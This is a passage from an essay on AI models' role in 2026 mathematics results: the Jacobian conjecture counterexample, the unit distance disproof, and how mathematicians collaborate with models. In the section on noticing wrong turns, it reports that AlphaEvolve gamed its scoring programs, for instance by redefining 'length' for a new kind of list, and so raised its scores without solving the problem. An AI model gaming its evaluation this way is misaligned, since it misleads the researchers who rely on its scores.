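If a is not zero, you can choose b and c freely, and then d = (1 − bc)/a and e = (1 + abd − b²c)/a². If a is zero, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b = c = 1 and leave d and e free. So for every value of a there are two free numbers, as in a flat plane.

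The formulas for d and e break down as a approaches 0, so the planes still have to be fitted together. Tao does this by writing b = 1 + ay and c = 1 − (3/2)ay + a²z, with y and z as new coordinates. The denominators a and a² then cancel. For example, d becomes y/2 − az + (3/2)ay² − a²yz. Each choice of a, y and z gives one pair in the slice, and each pair comes from exactly one choice, so the slice is ordinary three-dimensional space.

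The three coefficients of the cubic that are still free to vary are the outputs. If you rename a as x and rescale, they become Alpöge's three polynomials, and the expression 1 + xy that keeps appearing in them is the number b. His three points also stop looking arbitrary. In these coordinates they are the three ways to factor s²t − t³/4, which is t(s − t/2)(s + t/2):

| Alpöge's point | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
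| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | (s − t/2)(s + t/2) |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | t(s + t/2) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(s + t/2) | −t(s − t/2) |

Here too, the weights come from a rescaling. Replacing s by λs and then dividing Q by λ² multiplies a by λ, leaves b and c unchanged, and divides d by λ and e by λ². Both equations still hold, so the slice keeps the symmetry.

The choice of slice still involves some luck. Each slice of this sort corresponds to its own cubic, and up to symmetry there are only three kinds, in which the cubic's roots are all different, exactly two are equal, or all are equal. Tao verifies by calculation that the construction works only when exactly two roots are equal, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for this. Still, someone who had thought of multiplying a linear form by a quadratic one and fixing the resultant would have had three kinds of slice to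 try, rather than 10⁵⁰³ maps. Coming up with that idea is the hard part, and Tao was working backwards from the known counterexample.

### Where the missing points go

When two roots of a cubic move together, two of its three factorings go to infinity, because a locally one-to-one map cannot let them merge. As the root of L approaches a root of Q, the resultant shrinks towards 0, and L must grow without bound to keep it at 1. If all three roots coincide, no factoring remains, so Alpöge's map never produces the output (1/27, 2/3, 2), which corresponds to the cubic (s + t/3)³.

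The determinant condition does not rule out this escape to infinity, according to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. Gao also describes another picture, due to David Speyer, in which you choose a point on a plane curve and move some distance along the tangent line there. For the curve behind Alpöge's map, three tangents pass through a typical point of the plane, so three choices of starting point and distance lead to the same place. On the curve itself, neighbouring choices merge. Multiplying and dividing by suitable powers of the variables cancels an unwanted factor in the determinant and sends the merging points to infinity.

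Once people understood the structure, they hardly had to search. The day after Alpöge's post, Gallagher gave a recipe for counterexamples in which a typical output comes from d different inputs, for any d of 3 or more. A theorem Andrew Campbell proved in 1973 rules out d = 2, so Alpöge's counterexample, with d = 3, has the smallest d possible. Gao then built new examples in four and five dimensions, with Fable helping on the proofs and the writing.

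### What is known of the discovery

Alpöge's post credited Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with the work that led to the map. Other people had been able to use Fable 5 for almost six weeks, since its public release on 9 June. In July, Monash Lens noted that neither the prompt nor the model's output was public, and Alpöge did not respond to Roytburg's request for comment. In September, van den Essen still found it unclear how Alpöge had arrived at the example. There is no public record of how many runs it took, how long they lasted or what hints they included.

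In one of two later attempts on the problem, Aaron Lou ran an internal version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without web search, so it could not look up the answer online. It reached essentially the same example. The run is weaker evidence of what models can do if the prompt contained more than the bare question, or if the July map was already in the model's training data.

The other attempt used the public Fable model. SonOfLilit, in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, describes showing one copy of Fable the answer and asking it for instructions that would lead to the map without giving it away. A fresh copy then tried to follow them. If it succeeded, SonOfLilit had the first copy remove details, and if it went astray, the first copy revised the instructions. The main ideas that emerged were to:

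- avoid the standard simplified forms of the problem, which make a simple example look complicated
- work in three dimensions rather than two
- look for a three-to-one map
- combine two maps whose determinants cancel everywhere except at x = 0

SonOfLilit is not a mathematician and knew only enough calculus to follow part of the work. The full instructions were denser than this list, and SonOfLilit doubted that Fable would succeed consistently with the summary alone. The experiment shows that somebody without research training could get the public model to rebuild the map once the right hints were available. It cannot show how the original search went, because the instructions came from the answer.

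### An expert's steering, or a question anyone could have asked

Two commentators quickly concluded that Alpöge had guided the search, though neither had a published transcript to go on. The blog post *the tool is not the author* says that Alpöge steered while Fable checked many more candidates than a person could. IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play* puts the same view in its headline. Alpöge had the background to guide the search, since Roytburg describes him as a Harvard valedictorian who has spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem, but that doesn't show that he did. Mass checking is also an unlikely explanation because the space of candidates is so large.

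The opposite reading is that anyone could have typed in the question. Choosing the problem took no unusual taste, because Stephen Smale had included it in his well-known 1998 list of problems for the next century. Two specialists, Tzuong-Tsieng Moh in 1998 and Edward Formanek in 2011, had even indicated where to look by suggesting that the conjecture might be true in two variables but false in general. Checking the answer took minutes, so a user needed little training to know that the model had succeeded.

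If the bare question had been enough, though, someone else might have found the answer during the weeks when Fable was already public. Perhaps few people tried. Perhaps each attempt had a small chance of success, which would have given an Anthropic employee with plenty of computing power an advantage unrelated to mathematics. Or perhaps Alpöge's prompt did contain something like SonOfLilit's hints. Lou's run is the strongest evidence so far that the bare question was enough, but only a transcript of the original search could settle which explanation is right.

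Work by other specialists may also have helped narrow the search before anyone wrote a prompt. Adrian Vasiu, a mathematician at Binghamton University, had worked on the conjecture with Alexander Borisov and Ofer Gabber, and a draft of their paper dates from January 2025. An AI-generated paper about the counterexample appeared the day after Alpöge's post. Vasiu said that it borrowed notation and concepts from the draft, and he suggested that AI models had trained on the draft. Alpöge responded in September that, to the extent that the link is plausible, the three deserve credit too.

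### Two variables

Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged turns Alpöge's example into a counterexample in any higher dimension. This doesn't help with two variables, where the conjecture was still open when Gao revised his paper on 4 November 2026. *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over $\mathbb{C}^n$ and its Complete Resolution* (October 2026) also lists that case as open. Zepeda-Rodriguez and colleagues mistakenly write that it has been proved.

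The ideas above do not carry over easily to the two-variable case. S. Yu. Orevkov proved in 1987 that no three-to-one map can be a counterexample in two variables, which rules out a direct copy of Alpöge's. Van den Essen's starting polynomial, x + x²y, also fails, because its degree, 3, is prime. Arne Magnus proved in 1955 that a two-variable map with constant nonzero determinant is invertible whenever one of its components has prime degree. In 2025 Thuy Nguyen raised the degree up to which the conjecture is known to hold from 100 to 104. Two general polynomials of degree 105 have 11,342 coefficients between them, so anyone looking for a counterexample of that degree will again need a way to discard nearly all the candidates without checking them individually.

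## Bringing a method from a distant field: the unit distance problem

The shortcuts in the Jacobian search came from algebra, the problem's own subject, but a model can also narrow a search by trying tools from another subject. Language models train on papers from every branch of mathematics, whereas a specialist in plane geometry may never have needed class field theory, an advanced part of number theory. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model used class field theory to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about points in the plane.

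### Erdős's question

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Seven points can have 12 such pairs, for example, if six are the corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1 and the seventh is its centre. A row of n points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2n when n is large.

A grid does better if you shrink it until some longer distance becomes the unit. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, uses a 23 × 23 grid, which has 529 points, and shrinks it by √5 to get 1,848 unit pairs. Other distances do better still:

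| Distance that becomes 1 | Its square as a sum of two squares | Directions | Unit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0² + 1² | 2 | 1,012 |
| √5 | 1² + 2² | 4 | 1,848 |
| 5 | 0² + 5², 3² + 4² | 6 | 2,348 |
| √65 | 1² + 8², 4² + 7² | 8 | 2,536 |

65 is 5 × 13. Multiplying it by 17 doubles the number of directions to 16, and multiplying by 29 doubles it again. Only primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 do this, and they get larger (5, 13, 17, 29, 37 and so on), so each doubling needs a much bigger grid. Erdős worked out the trade-off and got n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c > 0. The extra exponent, c/log log n, shrinks towards 0, but very slowly. Even when n has a million digits, log log n is only about 15.

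He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The conjecture is usually stated as a maximum of n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to 0 as n grows. Mathematicians could prove only much weaker bounds. Two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points, so no two points can share more than two unit-distance neighbours. Erdős used this to derive an upper bound of about n^(3/2). Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered it to a constant times n^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has improved that exponent since. Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) gives one reason. If you replace the unit circle with a parabola, some arrangements do reach n^(4/3), so a better bound would have to use something special about circles.

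There was also evidence for Erdős's view. For most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, the maximum is only about n log n, according to OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*. The same paper contains the model's theorem that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs.

The conjecture is about growth, so no single arrangement can refute it, and the proof has to supply an infinite sequence of them. You therefore can't check this counterexample by substituting a few numbers, as you can with Alpöge's map.

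### How number theory supplies the points

We can treat the plane as the complex numbers, so that the point (a, b) becomes a + bi. We need many complex numbers of the same length, which I will call steps, and a set of points where adding a step to one point usually gives another point in the set. Rescaling then makes the common length 1.

On the grid, the steps come from factoring primes. In the Gaussian integers (the numbers a + bi with a and b integers), 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a number of length √65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which are two of the eight directions in the table. With t such primes, there are 2ᵗ ways to choose the factors.

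The new construction gets more choices out of the same primes by factoring them in a larger number system. A number field consists of the fractions together with some extra numbers, such as i, and everything you can build from them by arithmetic. Its degree D is how many fractions it takes to specify one element. Numbers of the form a + bi have degree 2. If you include √3 as well, a typical element is a + bi + c√3 + di√3, so the degree is 4, and 13 now breaks into four factors:

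- 13 = (4 + √3)(4 − √3)
- 4 + √3 = ½(2 + √3 + 3i) × ½(2 + √3 − 3i)
- 4 − √3 = ½(2 − √3 + 3i) × ½(2 − √3 − 3i)

Taking one factor from each of the last two lines can give −2 + 3i, which is already in the grid. It can also give ½(5 − 3√3i), a new point with squared length (25 + 27)/4 = 13. In a suitable field of degree D, each prime breaks into D/2 such pairs, so t primes give 2^(tD/2) choices.

Choosing the points is harder than on a grid, because the integers of a large field crowd together in the plane. The powers of 2 − √3, which is about 0.27, come as close to 0 as you like. But replacing √3 with −√3 turns 2 − √3 into 2 + √3, or about 3.73. Replacements like this give different versions of a number, and a nonzero integer of the field cannot be tiny in all of them. The construction therefore uses all D/2 versions as coordinates in a space of D/2 complex dimensions, where the integers form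 an evenly spaced lattice. It takes the lattice points inside a large box and projects them to the plane by keeping only the first coordinate, which sends no two points to the same place. It also uses fields in which a step has the same length in every version, so a step cannot move a point far outside the box in another coordinate.

Tao's rough count shows why this beats the grid. If the t primes are all about the size of T, the box holds about n = T^(tD/2) points, and each point has about 2^(tD/2) steps. The number of steps per point is therefore about n^(log 2/log T). Erdős kept the degree at 2 and used more and more primes, so T had to grow and the exponent shrank towards 0. The OpenAI model kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow, so the exponent stayed the same.

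The real exponent is far smaller than this count suggests, mainly because unique factorization can fail in large fields. When it does, number theorists factor into ideals, which are sets of numbers that behave like factors, but some combinations of ideals do not correspond to any number. The combinations fall into a finite number h of classes, so at least 2^(tD/2)/h of them must share a class. Dividing one combination by another in the same class gives a number, and dividing that number by its complex conjugate gives a step of length 1. The argument therefore works if h grows more slowly than 2^(tD/2).

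That requires an endless sequence of fields in which the degree rises, the chosen primes keep splitting completely and h stays under control. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 provides such sequences. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, built from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, in which 101 splits completely at every stage. The symmetries of the whole tower of fields form a group with 5 generators (symmetries that combine to give all the others) and at most 6 relations between them. By the theorem, a finite group of this kind with 5 generators needs more than 5²/4 = 6.25 relations, so this group is infinite and the tower never ends.

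### Why specialists had missed it

Most of these ingredients were already in print. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which chosen primes split. Alon and colleagues say that letting the degree grow is a new ingredient.

Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote that companion paper, explains why this was easy to miss. The natural way to generalize the grid is to pick another field and take larger and larger sets of its integers. Whichever field you pick, this gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a higher degree would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. Increasing the degree occurred to him, but he called it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. He thought models might have an edge because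 they can persist with such calculations without being overwhelmed.

Many others never looked for a counterexample. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, writes that it never occurred to him to try. Bloom points out that a mathematician would have had to work seriously on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture despite Erdős's repeated opinion that it was true, believe that other number fields could help, and know enough class field theory to finish. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who worked on the AI proof for the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one. But she adds that without that proof, nobody had a reason to bring them together.

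OpenAI asked the model for a proof or a disproof and did not mention number theory. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, found that it spent most of its effort on counterexamples. It moved quickly through ideas from many fields, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. This looks like guided search across subjects, and other companies' models may be capable of it too. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access arrived at the same central architecture after 15 rounds of exploration. However, the researchers ran them after OpenAI's announcement, so they already knew that a model could solve the problem.

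Gowers would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation", and Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. He also concluded that if problems like this stay open because the people working on them do not know the right neighbouring field, specialization has made mathematicians miss some good results.

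### Better exponents and a second conjecture

The model's proof gave no value for δ. The simplified version by Alon and colleagues gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so small that n^δ reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised δ to 0.014 the same month, which reduces the number of digits needed to 22. Among other changes, Sawin used small primes that do not split completely, which the original proof had excluded.

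Sawin's formula has several parameters that others could tune. By 21 May a contributor to Bloom's website had reached 0.0318 with numbers from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, according to *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a public table of the records. Within days Eric Naslund, working with the same model, improved parts of the argument itself and reached 0.0358. Emmerich, who is not a specialist in algebraic number theory, treated the choice of parameters as an optimization problem. A run of under ten minutes on an ordinary computer improved Sawin's value to 0.0152 without changing his main set of primes. However, Sawin proved that this method cannot raise the full exponent above about 1.243, which is short of the upper bound of 4/3.

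The idea of raising the degree soon settled another question, about sums and products. If an element may pair with itself, the set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 7 different sums of two elements and 9 different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10 sums and 7 products. Sets with few sums seem to have many products, and vice versa. According to the sum-product conjecture, the larger of the two counts for a set A is always at least |A|^(2−o(1)), which is close to the square of the set's size.

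Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, built arbitrarily large sets A of real numbers with at most |A|^(2−c) distinct pairwise sums and at most |A|^(2−c) distinct pairwise products, for a fixed c above 0. They multiplied a box of integers from a number field by a box of units (integers whose reciprocals are also integers), and let the degree of the field grow with the set. They say the unit distance result inspired them to revisit the problem. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested one short lemma, but the main ideas were human.

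Their result leaves the conjecture open for ordinary whole numbers. Lemley and Chew (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, later proved that the construction cannot produce counterexamples inside any fixed number field, so the field's degree must grow. Sawin found serious obstacles to using the method for two related problems, unit distances in three dimensions and the smallest number of different distances among n points.

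### Recombination or new theory

In August 2026 the mathematician Kasra Rafi and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that AI's successes in mathematics were either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, they described current models as "weak at building any deep and sustained new theory", though they expected that to change, probably soon.

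The unit distance proof fits this description well. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Bloom notes that the proof adds no powerful geometric tool, whereas proving Erdős's conjecture would probably have required one. Gowers first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn it was a disproof.

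But much good human mathematics is recombination too. The sum-product disproof adapted a construction by Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley to towers of fields that Jacques Martinet had built long before. It would also count as a new use of known techniques by Rafi and Schneier's standard, so the standard does not cleanly separate models from mathematicians. Shankar thought the AI proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas".

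Gowers suggests treating the difference as one of degree, by measuring a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert without a k-bit hint could still try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so each extra bit doubles the search. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize the grid, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the full series is fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's earlier proof about distinct distances, which needed several surprising ideas. He sees no clear reason why models would remain limited to short series.

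The October 2026 release contained a harder case for Rafi and Schneier: a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The result is a proof rather than a counterexample, and if Moshkovitz is right, it is also more than a new use of a known technique.

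However, a new construction is not necessarily a new theory. For Rafi and Schneier, a new theory identifies the objects central to a question and develops a framework for understanding them. *Math after AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes a highly specific trick from an insight or technique that people can use broadly. Guth and Katz's work is of the second kind, because the tools they brought into combinatorial geometry led to solutions of many further problems.

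The unit distance proof partly meets this standard. Its tools were old, but raising the degree has already worked on a second famous conjecture, and mathematicians now call the technique "vertical amplification". For Unique Games, Moshkovitz's judgement is good evidence that the construction is new, but not that it will explain anything beyond the conjecture it was built to prove. The best evidence of that would be other researchers using the construction to solve problems that OpenAI's model was never given.

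## What mathematicians contribute when they work with a model

Mathematicians who work with a model usually do more than ask it a question, although OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture after receiving little more than that. They choose the problem, split it into steps, suggest ideas or references, notice when the model has gone wrong, decide when the result is complete, and explain it so that others can use it. Several mathematicians have published detailed accounts of who did what. The accounts from 2025 concern models much weaker than today's, and AI systems have since taken over some of the tasks above.

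### Choosing a problem

Ernest Ryu's problem was about Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which dates from 1983. The method searches for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill, keeping some momentum from earlier steps. The functions are convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, but the bowl may have a flat bottom with many lowest points. Mathematicians knew that the height approaches its minimum, but not whether the points the method steps through settle in one place or keep drifting across the flat bottom.

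Ryu and several other researchers had already tried to answer this question and failed. He returned to it in October 2025 because he suspected that people had overlooked a simple solution, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025). He worked with GPT-5 for about 12 hours over three days and tried nearly a dozen approaches before one succeeded. Ryu estimates that the work could have taken weeks without the model, and says he would have given up after three days.

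QMA is a class of yes-or-no problems for which a quantum computer can check, with some chance of error, a proof that is itself a quantum state. In June 2025 Stacey Jeffery and Freek Witteveen showed how to make the chance of rejecting a valid proof as small as 1/exp(exp(n)), where n is the size of the problem. A talk by Witteveen in August led Scott Aaronson to ask him whether any method that treats the checking procedure as a black box could do better. About a week later the two had a proof that none can. Aaronson (2025) explains in *The QMA Singularity* that they used GPT-5 for one technical step of the proof.

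Both men relied on knowing their fields, but a poor choice of problem matters less when an attempt takes little effort. For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues gave 11 faculty members and senior researchers in mathematics access to AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind system that evolves programs, for three months. They interviewed the participants after three or four weeks and analysed the interviews along with chat messages and the logs of more than 2,300 experiments.

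The participants rarely began with a finished question. Most typed in a rough description, ran a quick test, saw what the system had misunderstood and changed the question. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process "intentmaking". Participants set up more than 200 experiments each on average, and some said they were trying ideas they would never have spent time programming. The study had no comparison group, and Bäuerle and colleagues all work for the company that makes AlphaEvolve, so the study is better evidence of how people used the tool than of how much they gained.

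Daniel Litt, who later checked the unit distance proof, told Epoch AI in early 2026 that he expected searching for interesting examples with a model to matter a great deal. Without one, the search may take no special cleverness, but it still takes a few days, and a busy mathematician will not spend them on an idle question.

### Splitting the problem into steps

Ryu did not begin with Nesterov's method itself. He first asked about a simplified version in which the separate steps become smooth motion, like a ball rolling around the bowl with friction that fades over time:

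X″ + (3/t)X′ + ∇f(X) = 0

Here X is the position at time t, X′ is the velocity, X″ is the acceleration and ∇f(X) is the slope of the bowl. Once Ryu and his coauthor Uijeong Jang had a proof for the smooth version, they gave it to ChatGPT and asked for a proof of the original result using the same ideas. That part was fairly easy. But *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (Jang and Ryu, 2025) reports that GPT-5 and later versions failed when asked to prove the original result directly. This is unusually good evidence that the way a person divided a problem made a difference, because the models succeeded only when they were given the proof of the smooth version first.

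In *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also began with a problem too hard to solve in one go. It concerned an elastic material containing a regular array of tiny pockets of incompressible fluid. Homogenization theory replaces such a material with a uniform one that behaves in almost the same way. The task was to find the equation for the uniform material and prove how quickly the error shrinks with the spacing ε between the pockets.

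Their system, AIM, uses language models to propose intermediate results, check them and correct them. Working alone, it made useful progress but left a substantial gap. The researchers then divided the problem into six parts:

| Part | Difficulty, as the researchers rated it | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the equations by scale | Easy | People, because AIM made errors in the algebra |
| Derive the equation for the uniform material | Medium | People |
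| Show that it has exactly one solution | Hard | AIM found the right theorem, and people refined the details |
| Show that the equation is elliptic, a condition that keeps solutions well behaved | Medium | AIM gave a nearly complete proof, and people also derived the result by hand |
| Bound the error | Hard | AIM found the approach, and people divided the work further and completed it |
| Show that the solution inside one cell of the array has a bounded slope | Hard | AIM, after people supplied the relevant theory |

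The finished proof is nearly 17 pages long and shows that the error is at most a constant times √ε, so making the spacing four times smaller halves the bound. The researchers' difficulty ratings did not reliably predict what AIM could do. It failed at the part rated easy, which was routine algebra, and did much of the work on the parts rated hard. The researchers therefore had to learn by experiment which parts to give it.

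Liu and colleagues sort their interventions into five modes:

- giving AIM a particular theorem, a strategy or a correction
- giving it a whole body of theory to work within
- going back and forth over successive drafts
- keeping some tasks for people, such as planning the proof
- supplying more context, or a different selection of mathematical tools, on later attempts

Newer systems build in this sort of cooperation. In *MathCoPilot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents propose several strategies and the mathematician picks one. Another agent turns the chosen strategy into a flowchart of smaller claims. The mathematician can click on any claim and ask for a proof, or have the system break it down further if it is too hard. Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of strategy to people because they think it depends most on mathematical taste.

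Cogentic, the system behind DeepMind's number theory results of December 2026, works without that choice. A coordinating agent divides the problem into several lines of attack, and separate agents pursue them in parallel. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the coordinator is not allowed to guess the answer or favour one line over another (*谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证*, 2026).

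### Supplying an idea or a reference

In the homogenization case, people supplied more than the paper's overview suggests. While trying to bound the error, AIM wrote a convincing proof that assumed, without justification, the bounded slope in the last row of the table. The expert thought the assumption was true and asked AIM to prove it, but AIM failed. The expert then suggested three sets of tools, unsure whether any would work, and AIM succeeded with one of them, Schauder theory. Liu and colleagues write that they gave only definitions, with no outline of a proof. However, the prompts they print include several lemmas about this kind of equation and parts of a derivation, so someone had already worked out much of the proof.

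Aaronson got his key idea from the model. He and Witteveen had a matrix E(θ) whose entries change with a number θ, and they needed to control its largest eigenvalue. (The eigenvalues of a matrix are numbers that describe how it stretches space.) They had to show that the largest one cannot start near 0 and then stay extraordinarily close to 1 over a long range of θ. Within half an hour, GPT-5 had suggested this function:

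Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = 1/(1 − λ₁) + 1/(1 − λ₂) + … + 1/(1 − λ_N)

The λs are the eigenvalues. If any of them is very close to 1, the sum is enormous. The sum is also a ratio of two polynomials of limited degree. Such ratios cannot vary too wildly, which was what the proof needed. Aaronson and Witteveen could easily check this themselves.

Readers of the post recognized the function from random matrix theory and from a well-known argument by Joshua Batson, Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava. Aaronson agreed that it should have been obvious and would have been if he and Witteveen had known more or asked the right people. One reader, Phillip Harris, then suggested using the determinant of I − E(θ) instead. Aaronson thought this simplified the argument and solved one of the paper's open problems, although he was still checking the details. So other people could have pointed them to the function,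 but the model was available immediately.

The idea behind Ryu's result is just as short. For any lowest point z, mathematicians already knew that this quantity never increases:

E_z(t) = t²(f(X) − f*) + ½‖tX′ + 2(X − z)‖²

Here f* is the minimum height and the double bars denote length. Since the quantity can never fall below zero either, it must converge. Now suppose that the ball keeps returning close to two lowest points, z₁ and z₂. Subtract one quantity from the other, and the terms involving the height and the squared speed cancel. If D is the squared distance to z₁ minus the squared distance to z₂, what remains is

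tD′ + 2D = E_z₁ − E_z₂

The right-hand side converges, so D converges too. D is close to −‖z₁ − z₂‖² whenever the ball is near z₁ and close to +‖z₁ − z₂‖² whenever the ball is near z₂, so D can converge only if z₁ and z₂ are the same point. Ryu and others had not thought of this subtraction in their earlier attempts.

The accounts differ on how much Ryu had to add. OpenAI says that GPT-5 suggested several of the key steps but could not assemble them into a complete proof. Jang and Ryu credit ChatGPT with the final argument. They also report that James R. Lee sent them a single prompt after the result was public. Given that prompt, GPT-5 Pro produced a proof they judged complete and correct on the third try. They say the prompt's only hint, which they call mild, was to consider pairs of points that the motion might keep returning to. But that hint leads almost directly to the subtraction.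 The prompt also started from the smooth version and specified which answer to prove, so it included several decisions that had taken people some time to reach.

Even with this help, the proof that Jang and Ryu print from that run has a gap. The model subtracts a growing integral from its version of E_z and then treats the result as bounded below without proving it. This bound would require the integral of t(f(X) − f*) to be finite, but Jang and Ryu conjecture in the same paper that it can be infinite. Their own proof does not depend on the bound, and the same idea of comparing two lowest points can repair the model's version. Still, the transcript supports their claim less well than they suggest.

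### Noticing a wrong turn

About 80% of the arguments that ChatGPT gave Jang and Ryu were wrong. They threw these out, kept a list of the facts that were correct, and asked the model to develop anything that looked new, even if it was only partly right. They also judged when an approach was exhausted. Ryu found that GPT-5 checked arguments better in a new chat than in the chat where it had written them.

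GPT-5 took five minutes to give Aaronson its first answer, which he could tell was wrong. He explained to the model how he knew, got a better answer, and repeated this a few times until the model produced the useful function. Without his explanations, the conversation might have ended with a confidently stated mistake. Other experts had less success with the same approach. Sam Hopkins commented under the post that his exchanges mostly ended in arguments whose hidden errors took a long time to find.

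AlphaEvolve's errors are different because a program scores every candidate, and the system can raise the score without solving the problem. One participant in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Participants often discovered that an experiment that seemed to be going well was exploiting a loophole in the scoring, and they had to rewrite the scoring to close it.

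Sometimes the scoring was accurate but gave the search no guidance. One mathematician wanted to slice a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (higher-dimensional versions of planes) as possible. The score counted only complete solutions, so a candidate that almost sliced every edge with five hyperplanes scored no better than one that needed six. The mathematician proposed giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but knew the mathematics well enough to warn that, in this kind of problem, slicing 99% of the edges is very different from slicing them all. The AlphaEvolve team used its knowledge of the tool to suggest a heavy penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search move through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

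Experts miss errors too. The first version of Jang and Ryu's paper included partial results for weaker friction, where a number between 1 and 3 replaces the 3 in the equation. ChatGPT had generated the argument, which looked like a natural extension of the main proof, and Jang and Ryu checked it less carefully because it was a side result. They later found an error that invalidated the whole argument and withdrew the results.

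Cogentic now does much of this filtering itself. One set of agents reviews each draft separately, and another compares drafts from the same round for shared mistakes. Both treat every step as wrong and every citation as false until proved otherwise. 新智元 reports that when a draft fails, the system records any lemmas that are still valid, along with the dead ends, for later rounds to use. Ryu had kept a similar record during his three days with ChatGPT.

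### Deciding when a result is complete

The DeepMind result shows why somebody has to decide when to stop. It concerns imaginary quadratic fields, the number systems you get by adding the square root of a negative whole number to the fractions. As in the unit distance construction, the ideals of each field fall into a finite number of classes, which form a group. For some classes, combining five copies gives the trivial class. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the number of such classes averages exactly 2 over all imaginary quadratic fields, and that the same is true for every odd prime in place of 5. Davenport and Heilbronn had proved the case of 3 in 1971, but for 5 nobody could even show that the average was finite.

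The best earlier bound, due to Kannan Soundararajan in 2000, was about X^(5/4) for the total over all fields up to size X, whereas a finite average requires a total of about X. In its first round Cogentic proved that the average is at most a power of log X, and in its second it proved that the average is bounded. Either result would have made a good paper, but the research team pushed the agents to find the exact value, and they proved that it is 2.

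It is hard to tell how much guidance this involved. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) says that Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and DeepMind and the only outside collaborator, guided the system's discoveries. 新智元, drawing on the paper's section about people and AI, says that the agents completed the proof before Pagano had worked out its central idea. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, reports that the papers credit the agents with the arguments. These accounts are compatible if the guidance was mainly setting targets. In that case, the decision not to settle for "bounded" may have been the most important human contribution to the first proof.

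AlphaEvolve users face a less dramatic version of the same decision. Some let an experiment run on after it had found a good answer, in case a simpler one turned up. They also wanted to know whether a high score came from a lucky configuration or from a strategy they could use elsewhere.

### Explaining the result

A correct proof that nobody understands is of limited use to other mathematicians. On 23 August 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. This means you can cover the sphere with patches and label each point in a patch with three complex numbers, so that the labels match up in a well-behaved way where patches overlap. The ordinary two-dimensional sphere has such a structure, with one complex number per point. Heinz Hopf asked in 1947 about higher dimensions, and by 1951 mathematicians had ruled out all of them except six.

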